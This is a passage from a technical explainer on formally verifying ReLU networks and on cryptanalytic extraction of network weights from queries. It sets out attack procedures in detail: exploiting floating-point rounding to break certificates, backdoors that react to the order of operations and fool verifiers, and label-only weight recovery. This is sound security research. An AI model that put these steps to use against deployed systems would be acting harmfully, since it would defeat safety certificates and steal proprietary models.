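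y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a = 0 or a = 1

In the loan network, the score's pre-activation on the line that Sotoudeh and Thakur studied is z = −1 + 3t, which runs from l = −1 to u = 2. The upper limits are therefore y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 1 − a. If a = 1, the second limit and y ≥ z force y = z. If a = 0, the first limit and y ≥ 0 force y = 0. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints with some whole-number variables, can search over the values of a for every ReLU in the network.

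That search is the slow part. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, but the constraints then also allow some outputs that the network can't produce. The value of a that leaves y the most room makes the two upper limits equal. It is a = (z + 1)/3, which gives

y ≤ 2(z + 1)/3

This is the straight line from (−1, 0) to (2, 2). At z = 0 it allows a score of up to 2/3, although the true score there is 0.

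Suppose the lender wants a proof that the applicant's score stays below 1 until age 26, when t = 0.6 and z = 0.8. The true score at that age is 0.8, but the relaxed bound is 1.2, which is too loose to prove the claim. Splitting the problem into two cases proves it, because the score is 0 while the unit is off and at most 0.8 while it is on. Recomputing the range of z for the shorter period also works. With u = 0.8, the upper line becomes 0.8(z + 1)/1.8, which is 0.8 at age 26.

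A verifier that keeps the yes-or-no choices is called exact, or complete, because with enough time it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A relaxed, or incomplete, verifier is faster but sometimes finds neither.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, an exact verifier that avoids most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programs, which starts with values that break some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It splits a ReLU into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing the same pair five times.

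Their example is a small network with two hidden units, whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. All the variables start at 0, and Reluplex proceeds as follows:

1. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5 and the first unit's output to 0.5 to match.
2. The first unit's input is still 0, which contradicts an output of 0.5, so it raises that input to 0.5.
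3. That input equals x, so it sets x to 0.5.
4. The second unit's input becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, so every constraint now holds.

Reluplex has found a valid answer, x = 0.5, without splitting either unit.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They showed that a network can encode any 3-SAT puzzle. Such a puzzle consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to hold, and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU checks a clause:

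c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 0 if all three statements in a clause are false and 1 otherwise. The sum over n clauses reaches n only if every clause holds, so a fast way to decide whether the network can output n would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The proof also requires inputs to be near 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues try to ensure this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 also meets this condition. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 fixes the problem, because for x between 0 and 1 the expression is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

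They tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large to fit easily in certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks, with 300 ReLUs each, replaced the table and took up less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every input to a network.

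Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under the stated conditions. It also found an error in one network. After "weak left" advice, and with a large vertical separation, the network should have advised "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but it sometimes gave different advice. Finding an input that triggered the error took about 11 hours and 116,697 splits, far fewer than the 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, conceivable activation patterns.

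Another property, which failed on 35 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst after an earlier warning. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

Reluplex can also measure robustness. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, it found an adversarial example at an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and proved that there was none at 0.025. For another input, proving that there was none at 0.1 took four hours.

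### Bounds on every unit

MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' tool, reduces the number of yes-or-no variables before searching. If a unit's pre-activation cannot rise above zero within the budget, the unit's output is always 0. If it cannot fall below zero, the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Only a unit whose pre-activation can be either positive or negative, called an unstable unit, needs a variable. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the computation MIPVerify needs grows exponentially with the number of unstable units.

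MIPVerify first estimates the range of each pre-activation with interval arithmetic, which combines the lowest and highest values of the incoming numbers. If this rough range doesn't show whether the unit is on or off, MIPVerify solves a linear program to get a tighter one. On one MNIST network, the whole process took an average of 3.5 seconds per digit, compared with 58 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues computed the ranges for all possible pictures instead of only those within the budget.

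MIPVerify handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test digits and certified the rest as robust. That figure is exact, apart from rounding errors, whereas PGD can only give a lower bound on the share of vulnerable digits.

Interval arithmetic is fast but ignores the relationships between units. Suppose the loan network had another layer that added the score and the premium. Over the ten years, the score is at most 2 and the premium at most 4, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 6. But the score is highest at the end of the period and the premium at the start. Linear bound propagation accounts for this by writing each bound as a formula in the input. The relaxed upper lines for the two units are 2t and 4 − 4t, so their sum is at most 4 − 2t, which never exceeds the true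 maximum of 4.

Branch and bound combines such bounds with splitting. The verifier first tries to prove the property with relaxed bounds. If that fails, it splits an unstable unit into "on" and "off" cases, recomputes the bounds for each, and keeps splitting only the cases that the bounds don't settle. The proof that the applicant's score stays below 1 needed one split, but a difficult picture can require a huge number of them.

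### Certificates from random noise

By 2019, exact verifiers could handle networks with about 100,000 units, but only when special training had limited what those networks could learn. They could not handle ImageNet classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) built a smoother classifier around an existing one and certified the smoother classifier instead of the original.

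Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f is most likely to choose. If the most likely class has probability p<sub>A</sub> under this noise and the runner-up has probability p<sub>B</sub>, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(p<sub>B</sub>)]

can change the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a draw from a standard bell curve falls with probability p. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, the radius is therefore 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

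The formula follows from the rule for Lipschitz certificates, which divides the correct class's lead by the fastest rate at which the lead can shrink. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability under noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Because the noise provides the smoothness, this limit holds for any original network f, however steep. The lead is the difference between two classes' Φ⁻¹ values, so it can shrink by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing it by 2/σ gives R.

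They also proved that these two probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius. If f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation, g changes its answer just beyond R.

On ImageNet, they chose the best σ for each radius:

| L2 radius | σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
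| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1 can change one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 values by 8/255 of that range each. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so ordinary accuracy falls.

The certificate is statistical because nobody can compute p<sub>A</sub> exactly for a neural network. The defender has to estimate it by running f on many noisy copies of the input. If f gives all of 1,000 copies the same class, the defender can say with 99.9% confidence that p<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when σ is 0.5. At this confidence level, the procedure can still overstate p<sub>A</sub> once in 1,000 runs. More samples can make such mistakes as rare as the defender wants, but never impossible. The guarantee applies only to g, so the defender has to deploy this noisy, slower classifier.

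### The 2026 verification competition

Designers of verification tools have competed every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided problem earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers rescale the points on each of the 24 benchmarks so that the best tool gets 100, then add them up. On a benchmark about classifying sentences, the tool NeuralSAT got 963 problems right but scored nothing because of 86 penalties.

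| Tool | Total score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. For an unstable ReLU, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The tool uses gradient ascent, as attackers do, to choose the slopes that give the tightest final bounds. It also won in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Designers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

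Three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems had originally taken days or never finished. The next table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
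| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems are easier because they allow changes to only a few pixels. The vision transformers are tiny, and their perturbation budget is just 1/255, but self-attention is much harder to bound than ReLU. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1.

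Another difficult benchmark includes 60 problems from six networks that researchers trained specifically to make proofs easier. Some of the problems were chosen because α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, more than any other tool. The best network trained this way for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a certified accuracy of 35.49% and an ordinary accuracy of only 57.19%. At the same budget, the 2024 leader on RobustBench classifies 73.71% of pictures correctly under the strongest known attacks, but nobody has proved that a better attack would not lower this figure.

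### Hidden counterexamples

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to expose. When two tools disagree, the competition's rules favour the one that reports a proof unless the other produces a valid counterexample. A tool that reports a false proof is therefore not penalised if nobody finds a counterexample.

On the vision-transformer benchmark, a tool called Act took first place by reporting proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200. But the benchmark's designers had removed most of the pictures with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the remaining set may not reveal false proofs. Act also received 10 penalties on other benchmarks.

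Some benchmarks therefore contain problems whose answers the designers know in advance. One consists of 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, converted into networks much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, received 14 penalties on this benchmark.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) instead trains networks to contain counterexamples that PGD does not find. It exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The 2026 competition used a version with 60 problems, and five tools each proved 14 of them. On the rest, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and received its only penalty of the main track. Vibecheck found 39 with no penalties, which put it first. NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties.

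A penalty can mean either a false proof or an invalid counterexample, because both count as wrong answers. A newcomer called Agate received 955 penalties, and its designer blames its poor result partly on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

### Dimming a picture to the edge of safety

A verifier with no bugs in its logic can still be wrong about the network as it runs on a computer, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round after almost every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so the order of additions can change a total. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the large numbers are subtracted first.

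Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues knew that rounding could affect the results, so they measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 simplex steps and recalculated when it exceeded 10<sup>−6</sup>. They acknowledged that this made the results more trustworthy but did not guarantee that they were correct.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned the rounding into an attack. They used adversarial training to produce small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, then looked for pictures that MIPVerify certified but that the deployed network got wrong within the certified budget. The attack has three steps:

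1. Multiply every pixel of a certified picture by a number between 0 and 1. Use binary search to find the dimmest version that MIPVerify still certifies, so that dimming it by another 10<sup>−7</sup> or less would lose the certificate.
2. Within the budget around this dimmed picture, use the verifier to find the point where the correct class has the smallest lead. That lead is now almost zero.
3. Change small patches of that point at random, by up to 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per pixel value. Keep each change that reduces the lead as the deployed software computes it, and stay within the budget.

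The changes in step 3 are too small for the network's true slope to matter much. What they alter is how the rounding errors add up, and this can shift the output by more than the remaining lead. Each software implementation adds numbers in its own order, so the attacker has to search separately for each one. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing the convolutional layers, with 32 pictures from each dataset:

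| Implementation | MNIST successes, out of 32 | CIFAR-10 successes, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It worked best on the Winograd method, a shortcut that speeds up convolution but produces larger rounding errors. In 18 cases the point from step 2 already fooled the deployed network, so the attacker needed no random changes. Many attempts failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before the search brought the lead close enough to zero.

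These inputs are counterexamples to the certificates, which were supposed to cover every input within the budget. The threat to ordinary pictures is limited, because the attacker has to choose the starting picture. The final changes are also about 20,000 times smaller than one brightness step of an ordinary digital image, so saving the picture as one would erase them.

An attacker who can design the network can exploit rounding errors with ordinary pictures. Jia and Rinard built a network whose last hidden unit should never switch on, because its largest possible pre-activation is exactly zero. The network compares this unit's output with 10<sup>−7</sup>, so a small rounding error can flip the answer. CROWN, a relaxed verifier, certified the network, but the attack worked on all five implementations. CROWN had merged several layers into one before checking them, which produces different rounding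 errors than running them separately. The attacker can also multiply the final scores by 10<sup>7</sup> and cap them at 2 and −2 to make them look normal. A company that accepted outsiders' networks because they were certified would be exposed to this attack.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with backdoors that react to the order of operations or the precision of the computer. MIPVerify wrongly reported a robust accuracy of 97% for networks with backdoors that react to the order of operations.

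### Tolerances and repairs

The competition's organisers face the same problem when they judge counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits, as long as the excess was within a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the budget, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a "counterexample" just outside the limits.

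Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof is penalised. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10<sup>−4</sup>, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof aren't penalised for it.

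If one of Jia and Rinard's pictures fooled the reference software, it would therefore invalidate a certificate, even if the proof were correct in exact arithmetic. A picture that fooled only some other implementation would usually fall within the tolerance, and the proof would still be accepted. Ladner and colleagues concede that no rule of this kind can judge such borderline cases independently of the software.

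The simplest fix is to verify a slightly larger budget than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that this guarantees nothing, because an attacker who designs the network can magnify the rounding error. A safety margin does help against the dimming attack, however. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the dimmed ones, because its relaxed bounds were too loose to certify pictures so close to the edge of robustness.

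One sounder option they consider is an exact solver that uses fractions instead of rounded numbers, but it would probably be too slow, and its proof would apply only to a deployed network that also computed exactly. Another is a conservative verifier that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true range always lies inside the computed one. This is more practical, but the bounds have to match the deployed software, and a switch to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware could invalidate them. PyRAT's designers claim that their tool is sound under rounding when it runs on a CPU. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem.

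The third option is to change the network so that rounding errors cannot build up. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, then each exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the computer's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, whatever order the software adds the terms in. For example, if both steps are 1/16, the error must stay below 1/512. Such networks are coarser, and researchers know less about how to train them to be robust.

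### What a certificate covers and omits

A certificate from a sound verifier covers every input within the stated budget, including inputs that no test would try. It applies to one network with fixed weights, so retraining invalidates it. It also proves only the stated property, so a robustness certificate shows that the answer stays the same but not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a picture of a cat as a truck, a verifier may be able to prove that it gives the same label to every picture within the budget.

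The budget can describe more realistic changes than independent changes to pixels, but proofs may then cover only a very small range. One competition benchmark tests whether a classifier for indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves. The leading tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but a typical property allows the camera to move by only a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees.

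A verified network is also only part of a larger system. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice that the ACAS Xu networks give, but they did not prove that aircraft following this advice would avoid collisions. That proof would require a model of how the aircraft move, which they left for future work.

Finally, the user has to trust the verifier's own code. Some researchers are developing verifiers that write out their proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require such proofs.

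## Recovering a network's weights from its answers

Verifiers and white-box attackers both start from a network's weights, which companies often keep secret. An attacker who can only send inputs and read the outputs can still recover the weights of some networks. The attacker treats the weights as unknowns, gets an equation from each output, and chooses inputs, or queries, that make the equations easy to solve. The most useful queries are close to kinks, because usually only one ReLU switches there.

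### The loan network's weights

Suppose an attacker can send any age and income to the loan network and read the score, but knows none of the numbers inside it. Along the path from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000, the score starts at 0 and is flat. At the end it is 2, and it is rising by 3 per unit of t. If there is only one kink on the path, it lies where those two straight lines meet:

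0 = 2 + 3(t − 1), so t = 1/3

A query at t = 1/3 returns 0, as predicted, so the attacker accepts the point as a kink. The kink is at age 70/3 and income 110/3, or about (23.3, 36.7).

Next, the attacker measures the gradient on each side by changing one input at a time. Just before the kink, small changes in age and income have no effect, so the gradient is (0, 0). Just after it, an extra 0.01 years lowers the score by 0.017 and an extra $10 raises it by 0.010, so the gradient is (−1.7, 1.0). These are the unit's weights. The pre-activation is zero at the kink, which gives the bias b:

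−1.7(70/3) + 1.0(110/3) + b = 0, so b = 3

With the rounded point (23.3, 36.7), the same equation gives 2.91. An attacker therefore has to locate kinks very precisely.

Most networks combine their units' outputs before giving an answer. Suppose the lender reveals only the sum of the score and the premium. The sum is 4 at the start of the path, where it falls by 6 per unit of t, and 2 at the end, where it rises by 3 per unit of t. Lines extended from the two ends meet at t = 5/9, where the sum would be 2/3, but the network returns 4/3. The path must contain more than one kink, so the attacker cuts it in half, repeats the test on each half, and finds the kinks at 1/3 and 2/3.

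At t = 2/3, the gradient of the sum changes from (0.3, −0.3) to (−1.7, 1.0), a jump of (−2.0, 1.3). The premium unit, with weights (2.0, −1.3), has just switched off. A unit with weights (−2.0, 1.3) that switched on would cause exactly the same jump, because

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

The two possibilities differ by a linear function, which has no kink. The jump therefore gives the weights but not their sign.

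### Networks that give the same answers

No attacker can recover every detail of a deeper network, because different weights can produce identical answers. Swapping two units in a layer, along with the weights that the next layer gives them, doesn't change the answers. Rescaling a unit can also leave them unchanged. Doubling the score unit's weights to (−3.4, 2.0) and its bias to 6 would double its output, but a later layer could cancel this by halving the weight it gives that unit. But reversing a unit's sign usually does change the answers, so the attacker has to recover the sign correctly.

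The goal is therefore an equivalent network. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, define this as a network with weights θ′ for which

f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) for every input x

Agreement on a test set is a much weaker result than recovering the weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt small networks that gave the same label as the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 new inputs. When their search for the signs had no access to the original weights, it got more of them wrong, yet the rebuilt networks still agreed with the originals on most inputs.

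### Peeling off one layer at a time

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the recovery of weights as a code-breaking problem. A block cipher, a standard tool for encrypting data, alternates linear steps that involve a secret key with nonlinear steps that everyone knows. A ReLU network has the same structure, with its weights as the secret and the ReLU as the known nonlinear step. But cipher designers make sure that a tiny change to the input scrambles the output, while a ReLU network responds to a tiny change linearly.

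Their attacker knows the size of every layer, can send any list of real numbers, and sees the full numerical output, computed with 64-bit numbers. The attack has five steps:

1. Search random lines through the input space for kinks.
2. At each kink, subtract the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. The contributions of all the other units cancel, which leaves a multiple of one unit's weights.
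3. Keep the directions that appear more than once. A first-layer unit gives the same direction at each of its kinks. A deeper unit gives different ones, because its effect on the output depends on which earlier units are on.
4. Compute each bias from the kink equation, and find each sign with a separate test.
5. Use the recovered layer to compute the inputs to the next one, and repeat the attack on the network that remains.

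Because the attacker can't change one hidden value at a time in deeper layers, they take small random steps in the input, compute how each step changes the hidden values, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights that would produce the measured jumps. On average, half of the hidden values are zero at any kink, and the weights attached to them have no effect there, so the attacker has to combine several kinks of the same unit. If one kink gives (2, 4, ?) and another gives (?, 2, 3), the second entry is 4 in one list and 2 in the other, so the second list has to be doubled, and the full list is (2, 4, 6).

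Errors also grow from layer to layer. A simple version of the attack had an error of about 10<sup>−6</sup> in the first layer and 10<sup>−4</sup> in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore refined each layer before moving on. They used the rough weights to predict where more of a unit's kinks should be, searched nearby for the true kinks, and solved the equations again. This reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> or less.

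| Layer sizes, input to output | Parameters | Queries | Bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 10, 20, 20, 1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| 40, 20, 10, 10, 1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |

Recovering the weights of the 100,480-parameter network, which was trained on MNIST, took less than an hour and about 30 queries per parameter. The last column gives an upper limit on how far the copy's output can be from the original's. The limit comes from comparing the two sets of weights layer by layer or, for small networks, from solving a mixed-integer program like those that verifiers use.

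Finding the signs was the main obstacle to attacking larger networks. If the layers narrow fast enough, the attacker can find a unit's sign by changing the input so that only that unit's pre-activation in the layer rises or falls. The output then changes only when the unit is on. In wider networks, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, but one of 256 has about 10<sup>77</sup>.

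### Finding the signs by majority vote

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this guessing with polynomial-time methods, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

Their main method starts at one of the unit's kinks. The attacker takes a small step in each direction, chosen to change the unit's pre-activation by ε and that of every other unit in its layer of d units by only about ε/√d. Together, the other units' changes have a length of about ε. The unit's own change increases this to about √2 ε on the side where the unit is on, but isn't passed to the next layer on the side where it is off. The network's output therefore tends to change more on the side where the unit is on. Later layers can hide this difference at a single kink, so the attacker takes a majority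 vote over 200 kinks.

They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1,249,802 parameters. It got 2,038 of the 2,048 signs right, and all ten mistakes were among the least certain results, which the attacker checks again. They estimated that finding all the signs would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer, using two faster methods for the first and last layers. The experiment covered only the signs, not the rest of the weights.

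### Attackers who see only the label

The shape of a network's decision boundary still reveals the weights when a provider returns only the chosen label, a defense that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov suggested against their attack. Without numerical outputs, an attacker can't measure a gradient or see a kink directly, but the boundary itself is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

Suppose the lender approves a loan if the score exceeds the premium by more than 1, and reveals only the decision. Along the approval boundary, both units are on below age 26.7, and the income needed for approval rises by about $1,610 per year of age. Above that age, the premium unit is off along the boundary, and the required income rises by $1,700 per year. The boundary bends at (26.7, 43.3), one of the premium unit's kinks.

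In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) search for such bends. They use bisection to find two nearby points on the boundary, then follow the line through them until the boundary turns away from it. To measure the boundary's direction, they take a small step in one coordinate and use bisection to find how far they must move in another to return to the boundary. They repeat this for every coordinate.

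In a network with three inputs, a first-layer unit's kinks form a plane, and the boundary bends along a line in that plane. Many planes contain that line, so the attacker needs a second line from the same unit to determine the plane, and with it the unit's weights up to scale and sign. The same reasoning works with thousands of inputs. To find which bends belong to the same unit, the attacker checks whether pairs of them fit a common plane.

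To find the sign, the attacker measures how far the boundary continues on each side before it bends again. Later units change faster when the target unit is on, so the next bend tends to come sooner on that side. The attacker again takes a majority vote over many bends. If only 55% of the bends give the correct sign, about 1,000 of them are enough for 99% confidence.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters, and recovered the weights with high precision. But the demonstration did not rely on labels alone, because they computed gradients from the network's own weights to save time and assumed that the attacker had already recovered all the earlier layers perfectly. They also did not count the time needed to group the bends by unit, which they said would be weeks.

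Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that grouping 100,000 bends in the first layer of that network would take about 94 years. Their own method converts each bend into a single vector that is almost parallel to the weights of the unit that produced it, so a simple multiplication shows whether two bends come from the same unit. It recovered the first layer in 6.4 hours and 238 of the 256 units in the second layer in another 4.2 hours. These runs still used the network's gradients to find the bends.

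They also tested a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 64 units, using labels alone. They recovered the weights of the first two layers and of 26 units in the third, apart from their signs. The second layer took about 1.8 billion queries and the third about 4.9 billion. At 1,000 queries per second, the third layer alone would take 56 days.

### Is label-only extraction really polynomial?

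Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues describe their attack as needing a polynomial number of queries and polynomial time. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) object that this description assumes the attacker can find bends for every unit with a reasonable number of queries. In accurate trained networks, they found units that stayed on, or stayed off, through a large number of queries. The number of queries needed to make some units switch grew exponentially with the network's depth.

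The attacker can ignore a unit that is always off, because it contributes nothing. A unit that is always on has no kink to find, but it still passes a weighted sum of its inputs to the next layer. If the attacker leaves it out, they compute the wrong inputs for the next layer and can't continue the attack.

Earlier researchers knew about such units but did not consider them a serious problem. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none that were always on in their trained networks, and expected the next layer's recovered weights to absorb any that did occur. Ito and colleagues show that in a label-only attack, even one can cause a substantial error. They recover what the always-on units contribute by using bends from the next layer, which are easier to find. The copy then gives the same answers as the original as long as those units stay on, and an attacker is extremely unlikely to meet an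 input that switches one off. Their work weakens the original claim of polynomial time, but makes label-only extraction work in cases where the earlier attack failed.

### Other activations and unknown architectures

PReLU multiplies negative numbers by a learned slope s instead of replacing them with zero. The gradient still jumps at the kink, by (1 − s) times the unit's weights, so the method for finding weights still works. But the tests for the sign work poorly or not at all, because a PReLU unit's output doesn't stay at zero when its input is negative. Chen, Dong and colleagues found ways to recover the sign and the slope together, and extended their attack to services that return only the few highest probabilities.

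As Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, researchers have also adapted extraction attacks to other activation functions. GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, are smooth and have no kinks. They do share ReLU's sign problem, because for both of them

act(z) − act(−z) = z

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) uses this identity on a component that multiplies two weighted sums, after applying the activation to one of them:

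y(x) = act(g·x) (v·x)

The attacker queries both x and −x. The sum of the two answers is (g·x)(v·x), which changes sign if g does. Their difference doesn't depend on the sign of g, so the attacker can work out the weights and their sign separately. The attack requires direct access to the component, which in a working language model has other layers before and after it.

In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) recovered weights by training larger "student" networks to copy the target network's answers, rather than by looking for kinks. They then merged student units that had learned the same weights. The target had one hidden layer of 512 units and about 407,000 parameters. The method failed with 60,000 MNIST digits as queries but succeeded when they added noisy copies, some brighter and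 some darker, to make 180,000 queries.

For convolutional networks, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who doesn't know the architecture can work it out from the recovered weights. If a unit's weights are zero everywhere except in a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, the layer uses a 5-by-5 kernel. The distance between neighbouring patches is the step by which the kernel moves across the picture, and the number of different kernels is the number of output channels. Many of these networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. This creates a kink wherever two values in a window tie, and the jump there is the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel. The attacker can work out the window's size from these differences. The method identified the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries.

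Weight sharing can also make an attack easier. Because a kernel has the same weights at every position, an attacker can combine bends from many positions to recover it. Chen, Tang and colleagues used this method to recover the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early digit classifier, from labels alone. The attack took 12.7 hours and about 2.1 billion queries, although the kernels contain only 2,550 weights.

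Defences against weight recovery have been no more durable than those against adversarial examples. TraintoDefend, for example, changes how similar the units' weights are to one another, which makes it harder to group kinks by unit. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that adapts the grouping step to this defence.

### How the recovered networks compare with deployed ones

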